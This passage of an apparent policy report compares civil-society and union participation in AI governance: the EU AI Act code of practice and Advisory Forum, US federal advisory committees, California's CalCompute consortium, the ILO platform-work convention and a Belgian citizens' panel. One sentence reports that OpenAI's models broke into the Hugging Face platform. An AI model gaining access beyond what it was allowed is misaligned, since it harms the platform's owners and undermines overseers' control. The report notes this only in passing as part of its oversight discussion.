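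Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobby paper, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google had also cast doubt on its participation. These threats gave the developers bargaining power because the chairs needed signatures from the largest companies. Civil society organisations had no such leverage. When Reporters Without Borders withdrew, the drafting continued without it. Others stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker if they left.

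On the five-step scale from information to veto, civil society was at the consultation step, with unusually frequent access to the drafters. The developers had something closer to a veto, though each could withhold only its own signature. Meta did not sign, so the concessions in the third draft evidently did not satisfy it, but it still has to comply with the Act.

### The code since August 2026

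On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against model providers. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code probably also saves the regulator work, because a small unit can check a company against detailed commitments more easily than it can judge from scratch whether the company's own approach is adequate.

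Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, critics were complaining about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

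The companies that signed have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. It can influence what a phrase such as "reasonable efforts" means in practice. Because its members are signatories, the writers and rights advocates who argued over that phrase have no obvious way to take part.

They can complain, however. Anyone may report a suspected breach in areas that the AI Office alone supervises, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Companies that build on a model and whistleblowers have separate channels. A complaint is only useful if somebody outside the developer knows that something has gone wrong. Benifei pointed out that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

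Another member of the European Parliament has challenged the content of the code. The Act requires providers to keep current information on the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The Commission says it can only judge the code adequate or inadequate as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If so, a mistake in one measure is likely to remain, because most large developers have signed the code and the Commission would probably not reject all of it over one clause about energy.

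### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created a permanent body for outside advice, the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board on how to apply the whole Act, including the parts unrelated to frontier models. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law with a seat on the forum, calls it the only formal body where civil society has a mandated role in this work. By law, the forum's membership must be a balanced selection from industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026).

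Applications to join the forum closed in September 2025, but seven months later the AI Office had still not announced the members. Civil-society organisations and researchers complained that it had not told them enough about the timetable or the selection, in a letter published as Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026). The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June in a press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The forum first met on 19 June, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026). By then it had missed the chance to advise on a package of amendments to the Act and on guidelines for high-risk systems.

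The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants, to serve alongside five permanent members: the Fundamental Rights Agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies. ECNL counts 36 non-profit organisations among the 174, or about a fifth. That figure may overstate the strength of public-interest groups, because business associations can also be non-profits. The Act reserves no seats for unions, unlike the rules of some US bodies. ECNL's count does not show how many unions won places, so finding out requires going through the names in the Commission's register of expert groups.

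Members give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, so officials largely decide which questions the forum considers. In July 2026 the forum had not yet chosen its co-chairs or adopted its rules of procedure. The voting rules matter a great deal to the non-profits because the other members could outvote them every time. The forum may also have less influence on frontier models than the Scientific Panel, a separate group of 60 independent experts that focuses on general-purpose AI and can alert the AI Office to a risk.

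### What joint drafting added, and who could keep up

The main advantage of joint drafting was that people could react to changes while the text was still open. Rights groups saw discrimination dropped from the mandatory list in March and could protest before the final version in July. With a single round of written comments, they might have learned of the change only from the final text. Participants also met the people writing the code, and the chairs worked for neither the Commission nor the companies.

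The process took just over nine months from the first meeting to the final code, and more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part by the end, according to a closing message to participants reproduced by CEPIC. That timeline was not especially slow, given that California's privacy agency took eight months to get from its formal proposal to its board's vote, after a long preliminary stage. Nine months is a reasonable time for writing standing rules on how developers should test a model before release, though it is far too long for responding to an urgent problem such as a jailbreak.

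Taking part was harder for small organisations. The AI Office held 18 working group and plenary meetings, and the periods for written feedback lasted between two and four weeks, one of them over Christmas. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Many civil-society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, while a large developer could assign different staff to each working group. Groups had to read a new draft, consult their members and reply three times, rather than once as they would for a single written comment. Anyone who dropped out after the first draft would have missed the change on discrimination.

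The AI Office could have reduced this disadvantage with little effort by publishing the list of participants and the workshop minutes, and by announcing the date of each draft in advance. Funding would also have helped. In early 2025 a project called EUACT-AI offered funding to experts who attend meetings and help draft Europe's technical standards for AI. A similar grant for the code could have paid for a second person at a small rights group or a musicians' federation.

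## Seats for labour and civil society on government AI bodies

An advisory seat takes less work for a union or a small rights group than the repeated rounds of drafting in Europe did. In the United States, Congress, the President or an agency can create a committee with such seats. Who gets a seat, and how easily officials can take it away, depends largely on who creates the committee and under what authority.

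### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 because advisory committees had multiplied and often worked out of public view. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), the act generally covers any advisory group that the President or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a committee must file a charter describing its task, announce its meetings, keep minutes and, with some exceptions, let the public attend. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Federal officials make the final decision and do not have to follow the committee's advice.

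An agency can appoint a union officer as a representative or as a special government employee. A representative speaks for the union, and officials expect her to take its side. If she is appointed as a special government employee, she has to give her own best judgement on the government's behalf and disclose her finances. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) gives labour unions as an example of a group that a representative may speak for.

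The balance rule does not guarantee labour a seat. When an agency creates a committee by choice, it must submit a plan describing where it will look for candidates and which points of view it will consider. When Congress or the President orders a committee, the drafters of the statute or order decide what balance requires. Some statutes reserve seats for particular groups. The Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, for example, must include legal representatives of children who suffered a vaccine injury and a lawyer who represents vaccine manufacturers. Congress could also reserve seats for unions in a law creating an AI committee.

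Officials can also get advice without forming a committee that the act covers. They can ask people for individual advice or information rather than a group recommendation, or give the early work to a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee. The act does not cover bodies made up entirely of federal employees, which may include the Accord's task force, and Congress can exempt other bodies by statute. The White House could probably have relied on the exception for individual advice and information when it met selected AI companies on 4 August 2026 to go through its unpublished framework. If so, a union seeking balance at that meeting had no committee on which to claim a seat.

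### How hard the balance rule is to enforce

Even where FACA applies, judges disagree about whether they can enforce the balance rule. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, public-health groups challenged the membership of the government's trade committees. Smith (2008), writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that the court could not review it because the statutes supplied "no meaningful standards to apply". Other courts review a committee's balance but defer heavily to the agency. As a result, according to the law-review article *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the rule is generally unused.

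The First Circuit has been more willing to hear these cases. The Environmental Protection Agency had barred scientists from serving on its committees if they received certain agency grants, and a non-profit argued that this favoured the industries the agency regulates. A trial judge dismissed the case for lack of an objective standard, but the appeals court reversed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020).

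In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, in the same circuit, enforced the rule against the government's main vaccine panel after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had replaced all 17 members. Murphy found that the new panel was probably not fairly balanced and blocked 13 appointees. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) explains that the medical groups that sued were able to do so because Kennedy had also removed their representatives from the panel's working groups. A union that never had a seat might find it harder to show a similar injury.

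A court can stop an unbalanced committee from advising, but it doesn't normally choose better members. The medical groups won their case but did not get a balanced panel. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that by October the panel had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. At the appeal hearing, the chief judge questioned whether Murphy had explained his authority to block the appointees.

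FACA requires balance on existing advisory committees but does not generally require an agency to keep one, so the government can also avoid arguments about balance by closing committees. The Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 by July 2026, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that the health department alone disbanded 77 in 2025, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year.

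### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress ordered the creation of the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The committee advises the President on subjects including the AI workforce, competitiveness and legal rights. The Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members in 2022.

One of the 27 members, Amanda Ballantyne, came from organised labour. She directed the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, which the union federation had opened a year earlier, according to Government Technology's *Who serves on the new National AI Advisory Committee*. Civil society had about six seats, on a broad count that includes foundations and policy institutes. Twelve members worked for technology companies, and another led the software industry's trade association. The remaining seven were academics.

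Besides having one of 27 votes on the committee's advice, Ballantyne co-chaired its working group on AI and the workforce and later joined its subcommittee on law enforcement. The committee's page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, shows that the committee also invited six labour organisations, including the teachers', communications workers' and electrical workers' unions, to a briefing on 27 June 2023. They shared an hour with a seventh guest, so an equal split would have given each less than ten minutes. Civil-rights and technology groups had their own sessions that month.

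It is hard to trace any federal decision to the labour seat. In January 2025 the committee approved draft recommendations to the new administration in ten areas (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*, 2025). The first cross-cutting priority was promoting American competitiveness and innovation. The AI Action Plan published that July had a similar emphasis, but the President had set the plan's purpose before the committee voted.

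The terms of Ballantyne and the other remaining original members ended in April 2025. None of the four people appointed in September 2024, whose terms run until 2027, is a union officer. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated in July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings, and readers had to email for the names of current members, so a union cannot tell from the page whether labour still has a seat. Anyone may nominate themselves or another candidate.

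### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise him on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. He exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) because of the "sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). Mayorkas chaired the board without a vote and could remove the other members at any time. The department promised a balanced membership in the notice, but the exemption removed the usual legal basis for enforcing that promise.

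Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs* lists the board's first 22 members. Thirteen were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Five came from civil-rights, research and other non-profit organisations, three were public officials and one was an academic. None came from a union. The notice allowed up to 35 members besides the Secretary, so Mayorkas could have added several union officers without removing anyone.

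The board helped develop a voluntary framework that the department published in November 2024. The framework proposed responsibilities for five groups, including AI developers, infrastructure operators and civil society. Mayorkas said industry had been "intensely engaged" in the work, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The civil-rights members therefore had a chance to influence a text that companies might choose to follow.

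The members served for less than nine months. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, effective immediately, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. In March the department abolished the board itself through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). It could do so without congressional approval because a secretary had created the board.

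### The AI Safety Institute's consortium

The US AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models, involved far more organisations. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 members, including developers, universities, non-profits and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. Members signed research agreements and contributed expertise to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming.

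This suited organisations that could spare technical staff, which favoured large companies over unions. Members helped develop test methods but had no collective say in how officials used the results. The consortium had no fixed share of places for labour or civil society, so the institute could admit another company without looking for another union. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

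### Unions in the executive orders of 2023 and 2026

The Homeland Security board had no union member. Yet in section 2 of the order that led to the board, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden told agencies to consider the views of several groups, including labour unions, "as feasible". He also said that "all workers need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining".

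An agency could satisfy the first of these provisions with a telephone call, or skip consultation by deciding it was not feasible. For the Homeland Security board, the order called for AI experts from the private sector, academia and government, but did not mention unions. Mayorkas went beyond that list by appointing civil-rights leaders, but he appointed no labour leaders.

President Trump revoked that order, and his Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives unions no role in designing the framework for new models. The only workers mentioned in the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks from the 2026 order are cybersecurity specialists whom the government wants to hire.

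The later order's narrower purpose explains part of the difference. A union has little to contribute to a classified test of whether a model can break into a network. But the order also lets developers and officials choose trusted partners, and the people who keep hospitals and power grids running could say which organisations most need early access. Under the 2023 order, their unions could at least have cited the President's words when asking for a meeting, although neither order gave them a right to one.

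### CalCompute's reserved seats

California's 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, Senate Bill 53, provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for AI, and reserves seats on it for labour and civil society. Three seats are for labour organisations whose members AI affects, and three are for public-interest representatives, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Universities and national laboratories have four, and technical experts have the other four.

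The Speaker of the state Assembly appoints the labour members, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints the public-interest members. The Secretary of Government Operations, a member of the Governor's administration, appoints the remaining eight. A governor therefore could not replace the labour members with friendlier ones, as Mayorkas could have done on his board. But the Secretary's eight appointees could outvote the other six members.

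The consortium's report must recommend how the state might decide which projects may use CalCompute. This choice matters because computing power is scarce. For example, a university laboratory studying AI in nursing might compete with a start-up for the same chips, and a nurses' union could have useful views about both.

The statute requires the report to reach the legislature by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. The section on CalCompute takes effect only when the legislature appropriates funds for it, so the Speaker's power to appoint union members has little value in a year when the budget leaves the project out. Even if the report is finished, it would only be a recommendation, and the legislature would still have to decide whether to build the cluster.

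| Body | Members | Labour seats | Civil-society seats | Role | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | 27 in 2022 | 1 | About 6 | Advises the President | Federal statute |
| Homeland Security board | 22 in 2024 | 0 | 5 | Advised the Secretary | Executive order and departmental notice |
| AI Safety Institute consortium | Over 200 in 2024 | At least 1 | No fixed number | Joint research | Research agreements |
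| CalCompute consortium | 14 | 3 | 3 | Recommends a design | State statute |

Labour has about 21 per cent of the CalCompute seats, a much larger share than on any federal body in the table, and compared with less than 4 per cent on the original national committee. The EU's Advisory Forum reserves no seats for labour. California could give labour such a large share partly because the consortium has a limited task and no power over companies. Developers would probably resist a similar share on a body that advised on whether they could release a model.

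### What unions ask for

American unions have mostly asked for influence over AI at work and have said less about who may use a frontier model. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published principles for a "workers first" approach to AI. They include stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI in the workplace, transparency, and a voice for workers in AI research and development. The federation also wants governments to set an example through the AI they buy.

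The demand for a voice in research and development is the most relevant to access rules. Workers who see a system before release can report problems while the developer can still fix them. But a voice in a company's research would not give unions a say in choosing trusted partners. No union signed the September 2026 letter asking the White House to publish its review framework.

Unions understandably emphasise bargaining, because a contract binds an employer, as the casino workers' agreements on new technology do, while an advisory committee can only recommend. A union with two technology specialists will usually help its members more by sending those specialists to negotiations than to a federal committee that may not meet. As a result, few people in Washington are pressing for labour seats in decisions about frontier models.

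The bills that the Congressional Research Service highlighted in its July briefing do not appear to fill this gap. It described the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as requiring evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 as covering transparency, assessment and security testing. It did not say that either would reserve seats for unions.

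### Who would speak for workers?

Most American workers have no union, so an AFL-CIO officer can't claim they chose her. Union members' interests may also conflict with other people's. A union could oppose an AI tool that threatens its members' jobs even if the tool would make treatment cheaper for patients.

This is a good argument against letting one federation speak for all workers, but a weaker one against having any labour seats, because the other members usually represent even fewer people. Union members can vote out their officers, while nobody elected the chief executives on the Homeland Security board to speak for their customers. Under FACA, representative members are also openly expected to argue for a particular group. Officials could add someone from an organisation of non-union workers, and could create several labour seats to reflect the differences between nurses, programmers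 and actors.

### Expertise and security clearance

A second objection is that union officers lack the technical knowledge to judge a frontier model and the security clearance to see the evidence. Most of them could not tell whether a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 was serious. But an access decision also depends on what happens to the people who lose a tool or have to wait for it, and a hospital technician may understand that better than an AI researcher. Some unions also have technical members. The International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, for example, briefed the national committee in 2023.

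The government already takes advice from union leaders on confidential matters. Members of its trade advisory committees can get clearance to read negotiating texts that the public cannot see. USTR's *Labor Advisory Committee (LAC)* lists the presidents of the machinists', electrical workers' and airline pilots' unions among its members. Mayorkas considered the Homeland Security board's subject too sensitive for FACA, but he still appointed a mayor and several civil-rights leaders to the board. Sensitivity alone therefore does not explain why he appointed no one from labour.

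These examples do not solve the problem that a cleared member can't tell her union what she has read, and so may be unable to ask its members whether a restriction would harm them. Officials could reduce this problem by keeping test results classified while letting her discuss the proposed conditions of access. They would also have to clear her well before an emergency, since a background check takes far longer than the 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June.

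### Approval without power

Another reason some labour and civil-society groups may distrust advisory seats is that a government can ignore its advisers and still point to their names when accused of listening only to industry. Arnstein made the same complaint, and the federal AI bodies give it some support. Five civil-society members sat on a Homeland Security board with 13 executives, and the Secretary could have dismissed any member.

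A seat may let a member see a draft before it becomes policy, warn other organisations about it where confidentiality allows, and put an objection on the record. These advantages are greater on a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, where the public can normally attend meetings and read the minutes. On a closed board, a member who disagrees may have no way to show it publicly except by resigning, and until then outsiders might assume she supported the advice.

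A union therefore has good reason to ask about a committee's rules before it accepts a seat. If officials have already settled the text and can dissolve the board at will, the union may lose more credibility by joining than it gains in influence. CalCompute offers better terms because the legislature controls the labour appointments and the consortium works before the state has chosen a design. Even there, labour votes only on a recommendation, whereas workers' delegates at the International Labour Organization vote on the text of international treaties.

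## Workers with a vote at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. Its member states send union officers as well as government officials to its annual conference in Geneva, and the union officers vote on the text of treaties, which the ILO calls conventions. In June 2026 the conference adopted a convention on platform work, which is work people get through an app or website, such as delivery, driving and data labelling. The convention contains the first binding international labour rules on software that assigns, rates and dismisses workers.

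### Four delegates from each state

Article 3 of the ILO's constitution (ILO, 1947) gives each state four delegates to the conference, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against her own government. If a government sends an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer delegate can speak but not vote. The conference can also refuse, by a two-thirds vote, to admit a delegate whom a government has improperly nominated.

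A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be adopted. If 100 states attend and all 400 delegates vote, adoption takes 267 votes, so 134 votes against are enough to block it.

| Who votes together | Their votes | Extra votes needed to adopt | Extra votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 167 | 34 |
| Workers and employers | 200 | 67 | None |
| Governments | 200 | 67 | None |
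| Workers and governments | 300 | None | None |

The workers can neither adopt nor block a convention alone. If all the employers vote against it, the workers need about five-sixths of the government votes to adopt it. To block one, they need the votes of only 17 governments. The employers have the same power. Workers and employers voting together can block a convention even if every government present supports it.

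The committees that write the text, however, weight votes so that the three groups have equal strength, and they decide by simple majority. Workers can defeat united employers there with just over half of the government vote. A proposal that wins in committee can still fail in the full conference.

Workers' vote at the International Labour Organization is the fourth step on the five-step scale of participation. Labour also had a vote through its one seat on the US national AI committee, but only on advice that officials could ignore.

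### From the questionnaire to the 2025 conference

The International Transport Workers' Federation campaigned for more than eight years before the platform-work convention passed, according to its *Historic victory for platform workers*. *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, a presentation from the ILO's training centre, dates the start of the shorter formal process to a meeting of experts in October 2022. In March 2023 the ILO's Governing Body, on which the same three groups sit, put the subject on the agenda of two conferences.

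In January 2024 the ILO sent governments its *Questionnaire* and a report on existing law. The *Questionnaire* asked them to consult the most representative organisations of employers and workers before replying, to give reasons for their answers, and to name the organisations they had consulted. A union could therefore see whether its government claimed to have consulted it.

The conference committee first met on the subject in June 2025. It held 26 sittings but ran out of time, and agreed only on the standard's form, definitions and scope and one provision on automated systems. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Platform work and informality* reports that unions wanted transparency about algorithms, while employers asked for "flexibility". The two sides also disagreed over whether the standard should be binding. *Is this a giant leap in the making*, by the international cooperative federation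 CICOPA, reports a vote of 1,480 to 1,064 for a binding convention with a recommendation, the ILO's term for non-binding guidance. About 450 representatives took part in the committee, and the vote totals are much larger because votes are weighted.

That vote's 58 per cent majority would have fallen short of the two-thirds needed in the full conference. If all the workers voted yes, all the employers voted no and nobody abstained, about three-quarters of the government vote must have been yes. The same split among conference delegates would produce 62 per cent, still too little. The workers could probably get a binding text drafted without the employers' support, but they had good reason to seek that support before the final vote.

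### The agreement of June 2026

The committee met again in 2026 and settled the text on 11 June, after nearly two weeks of meetings and a full night of talks (Dawn, *World’s first gig work treaty heads towards ILO approval*, 2026). De Stefano (2026) writes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated several articles behind closed doors, with the committee's chair present. These articles cover the responsible use of automated systems, explanation and review, and the closing of workers' accounts. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side during the talks.

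This time governments complained of being left out. In its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), the EU objected that employers and workers had presented governments with a "fait accompli". It called this "unacceptable", since governments would have to ratify and implement the result. But governments had little power to reopen the deal, because employers and workers together held two-thirds of the weighted vote in committee, enough to defeat any amendment even if every government supported it.

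The full conference adopted the convention on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). Britain and India abstained. An American representative told delegates that the United States did not support a prescriptive, binding convention in fast-evolving areas of the economy, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*. Most employers evidently accepted the text, since there were only eight votes against it. The World Employment Confederation, the staffing industry's association, said in *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) that its members could be "reasonably satisfied".

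The negotiators failed to agree on the recommendation, and workers lost more than its non-binding status might suggest. Many replies to the August 2025 draft had asked for a shorter convention based on principles, so the ILO's staff moved detailed protections into the draft recommendation, including bans on processing data about workers' private conversations and union membership. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention* (2026) objected that the staff had also moved specific language on discrimination and harm to health from automated systems. When the talks on the recommendation failed, no adopted document contained these details. The convention still requires "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work, but leaves each state to work out what that involves.

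### What the convention requires of automated systems

The committee settled only one provision on automated systems in 2025, and it became Article 13 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The article requires states to make platforms tell workers, before they start, about any automated system that monitors, evaluates or makes decisions about their work. Platforms must also explain how far the system affects working conditions or access to work, and give the same information to workers' representatives. The article applies equally to employees and the self-employed.

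Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a written explanation of "significant decisions that adversely impact" her working arrangements and access to work. She can also ask for a review if an automated system withholds money due to her, suspends or closes her account, or dismisses her. The August 2025 draft went further and would have given her an explanation of any decision affecting working conditions and a "human review". The final text calls for review "as appropriate" and requires states to ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano reads this as a right to have the decision reconsidered by a person who can reverse it. A platform might argue that employing someone to supervise an automated review is enough.

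The International Trade Union Confederation had asked for much more in its comments on the August draft. ITUC (2025) proposed a right to appeal and a duty to consult workers' representatives about automated systems, with a view to collective agreements. It also wanted to empower a public authority, with access to the source code, to authorise a platform's automated systems before use, unless a collective agreement already covered their effects. This is the union demand that comes closest to government review of a frontier model before release. The convention contains none of these proposals.

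### How "unjustified" became "unlawful"

The change in wording is clearest in the rule on deactivation, the platforms' term for closing a worker's account. For a driver or courier, this usually amounts to dismissal.

| Text | What states must prohibit | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, August 2025 | Suspending or closing an account, or ending the work relationship | Discriminatory or otherwise unjustified |
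| ITUC's proposal, 2025 | The same, and restricting an account | Discriminatory or otherwise unjustified |
| Draft, March 2026 | Suspending or closing an account, or ending the work relationship | Discriminatory or otherwise unjustified |
| Adopted Article 17, June 2026 | Suspending or closing an account, or ending the work relationship | Discriminatory or otherwise unlawful |

Suppose an algorithm closes a courier's account because her deliveries were late during a snowstorm. She could have argued under the drafts that the snow made the decision unjustified, but the adopted text requires her to identify a law or legal principle that the platform broke. That may be easy where strong rules on unfair dismissal cover all workers, but many countries protect only employees in this way, and most platform workers are self-employed.

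De Stefano argues that "unlawful" also includes breaches of general principles such as good faith, so it covers groundless or arbitrary deactivations. This reading is plausible where contract law already contains such a principle. Elsewhere, it would give the courier little new protection.

The unions also failed to get the word "restriction" into the article. They had explained that a platform can punish a worker by hiding her profile or sending her fewer jobs without formally suspending her. De Stefano would treat this as a kind of suspension. A platform's lawyers could reply that the unions proposed the word because the draft did not cover restrictions, and that the conference left it out.

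The origin of "unlawful" is hard to trace because the spokespersons settled this article in private. The change favours platforms, so it probably came from the employers, perhaps in return for something else in the package. De Stefano acknowledges that the articles negotiated this way have a thinner history than those debated in committee, and that courts will have to rely mainly on the text. Their vote gave the workers' spokespersons a place in the negotiations, but couriers who weren't there had no more information about any trade than the general public.

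### Limits of the vote

The convention binds only states that choose to ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it could not bind any state before June 2027. States can carry it out through legislation, collective agreements or court decisions, and they can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting both sides.

The process was also slow. The conference adopted the text 39 months after the Governing Body put it on the agenda, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models began and ended within 18 days.

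The convention covers only digital labour platforms, although many ordinary employers use similar software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of US managers worked in firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. A warehouse employee dismissed by such a tool gets no rights from the convention. The convention also does not address which AI models a company may release. Its closest connection to frontier models is through the people who label and check training data for AI developers, often on online platforms. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, by Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, assessed how well the draft addressed these workers' problems.

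These data workers had no delegates of their own. Each country's single worker delegate usually comes from its largest union federation, which may have few members who work informally or find jobs through an app. The convention applies to the informal economy, but informal workers had to rely on others to vote on their behalf.

Civil-society groups had no vote. Privacy International's *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy* describes how the group answered the 2024 questionnaire, signed a declaration with more than 30 other organisations and commented on the drafts. The group asked for a public register of platforms' automated systems, independent audits and notice before deactivation. The adopted text requires none of them. The unions' losses suggest that a vote would not have guaranteed civil-society groups a better result, but it would have given the other parties more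 reason to negotiate with them.

### What a national government could copy

A government could give worker and employer representatives voting seats on a body that writes AI rules, and let workers' and employers' own organisations nominate them. It could also ask agencies to report whom they consulted, as the ILO did in its questionnaire, and publish a full draft between two rounds of discussion. None of this requires a treaty, and the timetable could be much shorter than the ILO's because a national body does not have to reconcile the laws of more than a hundred countries.

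The ILO's voting proportions would give workers less influence on a national body. At the ILO, workers who cannot persuade the employers can seek support from many governments with different views, but a national executive normally has one position. If it held two of the four votes on a national body, with one each for workers and employers, it could reach a two-thirds majority with the employers' support alone. Workers would have real influence only when the government and employers disagreed, or if the rules required the consent of both workers and employers.

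Governments also find it easier to share votes on a convention because they can later decline to ratify it, but an access rule would bind companies and users at home as soon as it took effect. In the United States, the Constitution also generally requires people who exercise significant federal power to be officers appointed under its terms, so a delegate chosen only by a union could vote on a recommendation but probably not on a binding federal rule.

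Dividing the votes between workers and employers works better for disputes about dismissal than for disputes about access to a frontier model. Anthropic and a rural hospital are both employers, but they may want opposite things from an access rule, while the hospital and its nurses' union may agree that they need the model now. The hospital's patients would have no vote because they belong to neither group.

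## Citizens' panels on AI

A citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, is a group of ordinary people selected by lot to study a public question and advise on it. It lets a government hear from people who belong to no organised group, such as hospital patients. Organisers first invite a large random sample. From those who accept, they use quotas to pick a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups with trained facilitators, and agree on recommendations. An organised campaign cannot flood a panel as it can an open consultation, because nobody can apply for a seat.

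### How Belgium chose its 60 members

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, commissioned a panel on the future of AI in Europe for the country's rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The ministry hired two participation consultancies and a communications agency to run the panel.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how the organisers selected a citizens' panel of 60 people. They sent letters to 16,200 people from a commercial database of three million residents. Half went to socially and economically disadvantaged people, who tend to volunteer less often. The organisers counted 1,170 acceptances, about 7 per cent, though FPS Foreign Affairs gives 1,070 on its website. In choosing the 60 from those who accepted, they deliberately included extra young people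 who would be voting in their first European election. Each member received 320 euros. Parents of young children got free childcare, and those who lived far from Brussels got a hotel room. Only three members dropped out.

The quotas did not remove every imbalance. Ten members had no more than a lower secondary education, although the organisers' target implied about 13. Quotas for age or education also cannot correct for enthusiasm about AI. Before the first meeting, members rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and nearly all strongly agreed that it had many useful applications. People who found the subject dull or distasteful probably did not reply to the invitation letter.

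### Six days and nine messages

The members met on three weekends between 24 February and 21 April 2024. They began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, from medicine to weapons, and questioned experts. On the second weekend they worked in groups on themes they had chosen and questioned the minister responsible for digital policy. On the third, experts commented on their drafts, and the members voted on each of nine messages. Almost everyone approved all nine. One man agreed with a message but abstained because he felt he had little chance to take part in the debate.

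The panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and wanted people to be involved throughout any decision that uses AI. Members were surprised that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as low risk, and asked for a higher classification. They also wanted developers to take AI's energy and water use into account.

Among other requests, the members wanted everyone in Europe to have a right of access to AI, and they wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that people misuse or that break EU rules. These two requests would conflict in a case like the shutdown of Fable 5, and the panel did not say which should prevail. This was partly because the organisers had asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations, since they expected technical details to become obsolete quickly. That worry is reasonable, but officials can praise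 a vision without adopting or rejecting anything in it.

### What officials did with the report

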